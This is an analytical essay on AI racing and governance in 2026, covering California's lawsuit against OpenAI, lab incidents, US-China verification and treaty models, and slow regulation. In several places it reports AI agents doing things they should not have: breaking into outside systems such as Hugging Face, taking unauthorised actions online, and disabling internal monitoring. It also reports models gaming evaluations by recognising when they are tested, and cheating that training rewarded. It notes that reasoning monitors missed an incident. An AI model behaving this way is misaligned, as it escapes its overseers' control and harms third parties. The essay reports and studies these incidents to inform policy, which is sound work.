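On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), he accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how many of the cases were serious.

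*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the penalties for 80 of them would total only $200,000, so the requested order would matter much more.

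OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support that reply, but they don't show that OpenAI took enough care, because competition could have led all four companies to neglect the same precautions. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it put speed to market ahead of user safety when it released ChatGPT. Both sets of claims remain allegations until a court rules on them.

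### How experts rate the danger of competition

Expert opinion gives some idea of how much danger people in the field expect from racing, though it can't show whether competition caused these failures. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025, before most of the incidents described here. The study had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

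One of the 24 risks was competitive dynamics, which the study defines as racing by AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts in the relevant area gave it an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. It tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) that competitive dynamics would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments added no new measures against AI risks. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The estimate isn't comparable with the chances of catastrophe in Gan's model, where a catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity.

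With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to 7 percent, a drop of 58 percent. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by only 44 percent, from 21.5 percent to 12 percent. This suggests the experts thought racing was easier to reduce than some other serious risks. But the study did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. They may have been thinking of the harms that racing leads to rather than racing itself.

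### Evidence of caution

Companies have also accepted delays. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and delayed its Astra model. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. The company also locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible for the attack, a model it had never intended to release. Anthropic staged its release of Mythos, with limited access through Project Glasswing.

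Some safety documents were released with the model or included more than a list of test scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 described a wide range of pre-release tests and included the company's first detailed alignment assessment. In a separate risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. Outsiders can check the arguments in reports like these, but even careful reports can miss faults. Anthropic's pre-release audits, for example, did not reveal how recklessly Mythos 5 would behave.

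Disclosure is stronger evidence of caution when a company could have kept quiet. Anthropic reported break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed, and OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts with its models' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment for the work but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Such openness can hurt a company. In his suit, Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. METR worried that its investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Companies have less reason to look for faults if they expect to lose customers or face a lawsuit after disclosing them.

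The pauses are harder to interpret. OpenAI slowed down after a public failure, when the attack had already shown that its safeguards were inadequate. A company that delayed a promising model after a private warning, while its rivals continued, would give better evidence that it could resist competitive pressure. OpenAI had a private warning in June but continued the test.

### Haste, error, or no known method

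A company may fail because it is hurrying to keep up with rivals, because someone makes an ordinary mistake, or because nobody knows how to prevent the failure. If a remedy was known and affordable, lack of knowledge can't be the main explanation. Telling haste from error is harder because it requires evidence about why people made their decisions.

| Failure | Was a remedy known? | What the evidence supports |
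| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI gave some testers days instead of months | Yes, more time | Haste, according to people familiar with the work, though OpenAI credits automation |
| Google published a model card 22 days late | Yes, publish it at release | Haste or a loose policy on experimental models |
| OpenAI ran tests without its reasoning monitors | Yes, monitors it already used elsewhere | Haste or error |
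| OpenAI continued testing after warnings in May and June | Yes, stop and investigate | Haste or error |
| Anthropic's closed tests had internet access | Yes, check the connection | Error, possibly made worse by haste |
| Anthropic's audits missed how reckless Mythos 5 could be | Only partly | Mostly no reliable method |

Anthropic's open connection looks most like an ordinary error. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the connection until July. Anthropic found three of the four incidents within about a day of starting to look, so it could have searched quickly at any time after January. A company in a hurry might not have searched, but an unhurried one that trusted its partner might not have either.

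According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the Institute's own tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A similar failure can therefore happen at a government body with no model to sell, although the company that built the model might have rushed its development.

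It is harder to tell whether OpenAI rushed. It restarted its tests within about three days of opening the July security incident, before it understood what the agents' communication meant. A company under less pressure might have waited, but even a team in no hurry could have thought it was enough to repair the known fault, as the security team had done. OpenAI blames poor escalation of warnings and gives no reason for leaving the monitors off. Nobody has published evidence that a manager refused a request for more time on these tests.

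Companies don't yet know how to reliably train models not to behave this way. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. Anthropic says that building tests that show how a model will behave in real use is an open research problem. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models behaved harmfully about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's new monitors for reviewing written reasoning would also have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the incident as a simulation.

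More testing time alone would not solve these problems, but companies still choose how much to build and run while the problems remain unsolved. Rushing can therefore contribute to a failure even when nobody knows a complete fix. Known precautions, such as cutting off internet access and monitoring the tests as they ran, would probably have prevented or limited several of the 2026 incidents.

The evidence that competition led companies to rush is strongest for shorter testing and weakened promises, where insiders or the companies themselves cited pressure from rivals. For the break-ins, the evidence often shows that companies knew of at least one remedy, but not whether they acted in haste or made a mistake. Test schedules, internal messages and records of who decided to continue could show which it was, and California's suit may make some of them public.

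## Can rival states hold back?

A government can make all its own AI companies slow down together, but it can't make foreign companies slow down. No authority governs both the United States and China, so each has to judge the other's intentions from what it can see, and a precaution often looks like an attempt to win. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes its rival feel less safe, and the rival's response leaves both worse off.

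Suppose the United States fills a new data centre with chips to look for flaws in the software of its own power stations. It could use the same chips to look for flaws in Chinese power stations, or to train a stronger model. Chinese officials can't tell from a satellite photograph which it is doing, so they build a data centre too, and American officials then cite it as evidence that China is racing.

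AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and nobody can measure its capabilities precisely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that two states could therefore both expect to win a war. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving that rival unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this. But a state that wrongly feared losing its nuclear deterrent might fire sooner in a crisis.

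### The case for racing and the case against it

Supporters of racing think the first state to control AGI could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. They especially fear that an authoritarian state would use this power to end free elections and control people permanently. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. If the alternative were a permanent world dictatorship, a government could reasonably accept a lot of danger to get AGI first.

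Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions behind this view:

1. Someone can build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Every other country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing or probably will.

They argue that racing would be very dangerous even if all four were true. Even with aligned AI, a losing state could start a war before its rival finished, or the winner could misuse its AI. Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs advanced models to study, so slowing down would delay safety too. But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Safety tests are also of little use if nobody can stop development when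 a model fails them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first state to build AGI would dominate the others. A state 15 steps ahead might, but a one-step lead might not be enough, and a rival could catch up by stealing the model's weights. Weapons also take time to manufacture, however good the designs are. An intelligence explosion could create a much larger lead, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would dominate. They admit that none of this is conclusive, and a short lead matters more as research speeds up.

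They also doubted in 2025 that a race between states had begun. Governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies published their models' weights. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. This evidence might miss a secret programme, but if they are right, an American attempt to beat China to superintelligence could prompt China to start racing.

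In the payoffs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach, a state gets 3 if its rival holds back, whether or not it races itself. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse for a state that can't influence its rival. If racing would make the rival certain to race too, holding back is better only if it lowers the chance of the rival racing below two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, but with any payoffs in this order, the case for restraint depends on how a rival would respond.

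### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If governments expect this response, they gain little by rushing ahead. The threat requires less trust than a treaty, and it could allow time for safety research.

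But states would have to know which projects would provoke an attack. A data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one serving customers, and there is no obvious point at which ordinary progress becomes an attempt at superintelligence. Both sides would also have to believe in the danger. If Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was a fantasy, they might not expect building a large data centre to provoke an attack, so the threat would not deter them.

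Escalation is the more serious problem. As AI companies improve their security, perhaps with AI's help, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, leaving missiles as the only threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that mistakenly believes a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre and fires on it, risking nuclear war. They can't say whether deterring rivals this way would make nuclear war more likely than an AI race would.

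Sabotage would also probably only delay superintelligence. Better chips and methods could eventually let developers train advanced models without large data centres, leaving saboteurs no obvious target. The threat of sabotage therefore seems more useful for enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one.

### What inspectors would have to check

Early plans for international control of nuclear weapons failed, but the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed on limits that each could check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that the political chances of an AI agreement can also depend on whether states can tell if others are complying.

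Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are. They could compare what factories produce with what each country declares, then count the chips in its data centres. Missing chips might point to smuggling or an undeclared site.

Because chips that serve customers can also train new models, inspectors would have to audit data centres and their training records as well as count chips. States would also have to confine large training runs to the audited sites. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a state's security. For example, an inspector who checks what a model was trained to do might learn about military uses of AI unrelated to the agreement.

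Secret projects are harder to rule out. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99 percent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. They estimate that verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Suppose the other 1 percent of compute went to one secret project. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, as in Gan's model, this project would do research a tenth as fast as one with all the compute. It would fall behind open projects that kept advancing but gain on them if they paused.

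### How long an agreement could last

Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for the other side to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) estimates how much time they would have by adding a second country to his model of the takeoff period. The second country starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods, which at first accounts for 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer methods left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

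Suppose both countries stop capability research and continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but compute keeps doubling every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up faster.

Gan then asks when each country would rather comply than cheat. In his example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country and racing is worth 1. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, but only 1 if the other country finds out and resumes its own programme. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Monitoring costs more when inspectors have less time to reach that chance of discovery. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is what each gains from complying instead of racing.

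| Months since the pause began | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and from then on neither country would agree to pay for enough of it. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, near the end of the planned 36-month pause. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If the follower promised to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors checked this too, the agreement would last until month 25.5, because compliance would be safer and therefore more valuable. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only 10.9 months, so limiting the growth of compute should also help.

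Agreements between equally advanced countries are harder to sustain, because a country that cheats has no lead to erase before it pulls ahead. Such an agreement could last 12.4 months if a secret lead of 12 months would be decisive, but it could not start if a lead of six months were enough.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as examples, so 18.9 months is not a forecast for a real treaty. In his model, a follower that cheated could get ahead for a while, but the leader would still finish the takeoff period first. The time limit therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it to attack.

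The result also changes when Gan uses the higher risks from his takeoff model, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather stay paused than race, even if the other country cheated, so its threat to resume is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement can then last only until month 10.4. If both countries complied for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 80 to 7 percent, provided that the first country to finish made the other's AI safe. If the follower's development remained dangerous, the chance would fall only to 79 percent. Like the model's earlier results, these figures depend on the 75 percent risk that Gan took from the AI Futures Project.

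### Two plans for an agreement

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend Plan A, a plan for delaying superintelligence to 2040, but don't predict that it will happen. In their scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal between the United States and China, but they make one in 2029. The two countries pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

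Under the deal, companies publish all their AI research, so other countries can see what they are doing and dozens of companies can catch up. Each government regulates its own companies, and the others check that it does. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the other's compute. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* assumes that the winner of an uncontrolled race would have only a small lead and would not slow down alone. It also warns that aligned superintelligence could leave a tiny group of people in control of the world.

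Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan avoids the hardest part of the bargaining. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but Washington would probably refuse both. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as a way of keeping China down. This seems the strongest objection, because better inspections would not settle which country should give up its advantage. Both governments might accept worse terms if they feared losing control of AI, but they would have to reach that view before 2029, or sooner if superintelligence arrives earlier than the scenario assumes.

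*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for not explaining how the countries would make decisions. For example, they might agree to ban unsafe research but disagree about whether a particular experiment was unsafe. In reply, a member of the Plan A team said the group had considered adding more structure and would welcome a better proposal. The team member argued that research transparency and the threat to destroy compute would still be a significant improvement, even if countries had to settle disputes case by case.

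Publishing research would also help secret projects, which could copy each new method. Plan A's pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example, though the two aren't directly comparable because Gan's pause begins earlier, at the Automated Coder. Plan A also helps other countries catch up, and in Gan's model agreements are harder to sustain when countries are nearly equal. Plan A's pause would probably need cheap monitoring or limits on compute to last five years.

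A treaty that researchers drafted in November 2025 would be stricter. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs and research towards superintelligence until people could develop it safely. Existing AI applications could continue. The researchers assume that racing to superintelligence is more dangerous than stopping, and that controlling chips can prevent most dangerous training. They accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would hurt industry and financial markets.

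The main weakness of this treaty is that it depends on controlling research. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily find out what a few mathematicians have discovered. Each improvement in training methods would let developers build the same model with less compute, so the limit on training runs would have to keep falling. Eventually the limit might cover so many computers that states could no longer enforce it.

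### Relations in late 2026

Neither government has agreed to anything close to these plans. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to hold regular talks about AI. The incident channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it doesn't limit what they build. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's systems, for example, the White House could explain that nobody had ordered it. But the White House would first have to know about the break-in, and in July OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

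On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The think tank IFP recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. This would leave less to do if both governments later wanted an agreement.

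For now, the United States and China disagree about how far cooperation on AI should go. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Donald Trump rejected global regulation of AI as Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement could reduce the danger of automated escalation, but it doesn't slow the development of more capable models.

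The United States also tightened its export controls that month. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said its new rule would stop foreign companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on American chips. The Treasury, which Bessent runs, helped write the rule. It took effect on 19 November, the last day of the summit in Shenzhen that Trump and Xi attended.

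According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant compute to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Washington can see the rule as closing a loophole, while Beijing can see it as an attempt to keep China behind, even as the two governments discuss cooperation.

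The two governments also disagree about *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. By May, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on that scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Companies can legally distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

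Estimates of the American lead are rough. Gan's example uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. If both countries' models follow METR's recent trend, a lead of that size would mean the leader's models can complete tasks about two to five times as long as those the other country's models can complete.

In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up with the leader. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens that to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which it picks up the leader's methods lengthens it to 14.9 months. On those assumptions, protecting American models from copying would give the United States more time than chip controls, though each would add less than three months.

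## Why do governments prepare late?

A government can write safety rules for its own companies and plan for an AI emergency without a rival's consent. But most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary in February 2026, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn them into law, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Experts nominated by more than 30 countries advised on the report. Governments are late partly because officials don't know early enough what to regulate, and partly because laws take years to write.

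### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a problem of timing. While a technology is new, few people depend on it and it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify a particular change. Later the harms are visible, but companies have invested in the technology and customers have reorganised their work around it. Genus and Stirling quote his conclusion in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

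AI fits this pattern fairly well. In 2021, rules for large language models would have affected few businesses, but the European Commission's proposal for an AI law had no chapter on such models. By June 2026, their dangers were much clearer, and restricting a single new model could disrupt a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite Collingridge's dilemma often ignore his suggestions for escaping it. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer designs that tolerate mistakes, and make decisions they could later correct. By that standard, a model that runs only on its developer's servers is much safer than one whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can withdraw it within a day, while nobody can recall downloaded weights. US law makes this worse. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight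 AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

Collingridge describes the problem as one of sequence. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a deeper tension between knowledge and control, and cites other scholars who treat uncertainty as central. Bengio and colleagues are also concerned about uncertainty.

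### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Suppose a danger has a 20 percent chance of being real and would do 100 units of harm, while a rule that fully prevents it would itself do 10. A government that waits until it knows the truth adopts the rule only if the danger is real. Waiting therefore does 2 units of harm on average if the rule always arrives in time, and 20 if it always arrives too late. Waiting is better than acting now only if the government has more than about a 56 percent chance of acting in time. The government's speed therefore matters as much as its uncertainty.

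Waiting for more evidence also becomes less useful if the evidence becomes less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A test that finds no dangerous capabilities in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same result would have been a few years earlier.

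Governments can partly solve this problem by requiring companies to produce the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, says that policymakers could greatly help research by setting up reporting systems for frontier developers. In the example, suppose a reporting rule costs 1 and raises the chance of acting in time from 50 to 80 percent. The average cost of waiting, including the cost of reporting, then falls from 11 to 6.6, which makes waiting better than acting at once.

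In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic followed similar reasoning. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but couldn't tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. It therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that were mainly about transparency. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

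### Two timetables

Amodei's essay is mostly about how quickly AI advances compared with how quickly governments act. He writes that four years ago models could hardly program at all and now they do most of the programming at the large AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act on a single subject. He accepts that legislatures are often slow for good reason, because governments have grave powers, but he worries that their recent steps are at least a year behind the technology.

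The EU's AI Act shows how long lawmaking can take. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission proposed the law in 2021, negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the EU published the final version on 12 July 2024.

Much of the remaining work concerned technical standards for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. A company that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and it covers only quality management.

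The EU responded by postponing some of the Act's deadlines. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before most of the Act was due to apply. It moved one group of high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The first of these dates is 16 months after the Act's general starting date, and time horizons would grow about 22-fold in that time if METR's recent trend continued.

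For frontier models, the delay matters less than it might seem. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, although the EU could not fine developers in the first year. But European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. The Commission relies instead on a code of practice, and developers who follow it are not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

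The United States moved much faster after Anthropic gave it a reason to, by announcing in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. An executive order was ready by 21 May, but President Trump called off the signing. According to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026), he said he didn't want to hinder America's lead in AI. He signed a revised version on 2 June.

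The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The rejected draft had set the limit at 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones the framework covers. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

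| | EU rules for high-risk systems | US pre-release framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | 2021 | May 2026 or earlier |
| Final law or order | July 2024 | 2 June 2026 |
| Details due | April 2025, then August 2025 | 1 August 2026 |
| Details ready | One standard in October 2026, others unfinished | About 1 August 2026 |
| Start | December 2027 and August 2028 | August 2026 |
| Can companies refuse? | No | Officially, yes |
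| Can the public read it? | Yes | No |

The comparison favors the US government, because a short voluntary document is far easier to write than a binding law for 27 countries. Still, the administration finished its framework about four months after the Mythos announcement. Governments can keep up with AI for a while if they skip slow steps such as legislation, public consultation and publication, but some of those steps exist to catch mistakes and prevent abuse.

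### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a separate export control directive to take two models off the market. The directive, which Anthropic received on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

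Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release.

On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit congressional authority. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. According to Just Security, the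 order itself could not lawfully have required permits unless an existing or new statute authorized them.

Only a small group can check how the system now works. In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, and on 1 September it sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government refused despite a September agreement between the administration and Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

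There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret, since developers could train models to pass them, but it doesn't seem to justify keeping the legal basis secret. Secrecy also prevents other governments from preparing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several gaps in what outsiders know, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose early access to the models it tests.

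### Who would notice an emergency, and who could stop it?

The incidents of 2026 showed that governments were poorly prepared. Companies discovered most of them. The UK's AI Security Institute caught Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions, but only during its own tests, and the Philadelphia police relied on Anthropic to tell them where the false murder tip had come from.

The American framework would probably not have helped with the most serious case. The June order provides for access shortly before release, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The order's tests also measure only cyber capabilities, so they could miss the danger of a model that can design viruses or automate AI research. The secret framework may go further than the order, but companies would still be free to leave, at least officially.

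Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says voluntary reports from companies have proved insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious cases, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and clearly defined government response capabilities before the next major incident.

The June withdrawal shows that Washington can remove a model from public use within a day, but the power available to it, export controls, is poorly suited to an emergency because it concerns foreigners' access to technology. As Anthropic describes the directive, it did not stop American employees from running either model inside the company, where an uncontrolled system could do a lot of damage. American customers lost access to Fable and Mythos only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. The directive also relied on Anthropic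 controlling its models. If a model had copied itself to someone else's computers, an order to its developer would not be enough.

Existing criminal law is no better suited to the task. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it includes no similar instruction for AI agents that break in without anyone telling them to.

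Congress has begun to consider the gap, and the Center for American Progress describes two bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act, as early attempts to address it. The Center, a critic of the administration, wants any president to have a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic, which the administration had just shut out of its own market, said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The two want roughly the same thing, but Congress has not yet provided it.

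### Does the public care?

Polls don't support the explanation that governments prepare late because voters are indifferent. In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly.

Indifference may explain more of the delay in earlier years. Amodei recalls that it was hard to persuade most policymakers to act, because people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency. A poll from October 2026 can't show what voters wanted in 2023.

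The poll also doesn't measure priorities. A voter can think AI is moving too fast and still choose a candidate because of food prices. Some of the worry is also directed at data centres. The Center for American Progress sees this anger as a sign of growing distrust of AI, and Amodei reads it largely as an outlet for broader economic anxiety. A local council can respond by refusing planning permission for a data centre, but that doesn't lead to any testing of AI models.

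The Trump administration doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over China, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Trump gave much the same reason for abandoning the May signing. This competing goal explains American hesitation in late 2026 better than public apathy does. Public concern may still matter if voters begin to punish politicians for inaction, and Amodei thinks the backlash has already made policymakers unusually open to new rules.

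### The case for waiting

Supporters of waiting can point to Anthropic's experience with its own rules. Amodei writes that when the company commits to a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, minor requirements can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its own policy fairly quickly, but a legislature may take years to correct a law.

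In the earlier example, if a premature rule prevents only half of the harm, acting now costs 20 instead of 10, because the rule costs 10 and the remaining harm costs another 10 on average. Waiting and always being too late also costs 20, so waiting is better if there is any chance of acting in time.

The European experience gives this argument some support. A law based strictly on the 2021 proposal would have had no chapter on the models that now cause the most concern. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the final Act still overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. In her view, the 2026 amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and merely gave Brussels more time.

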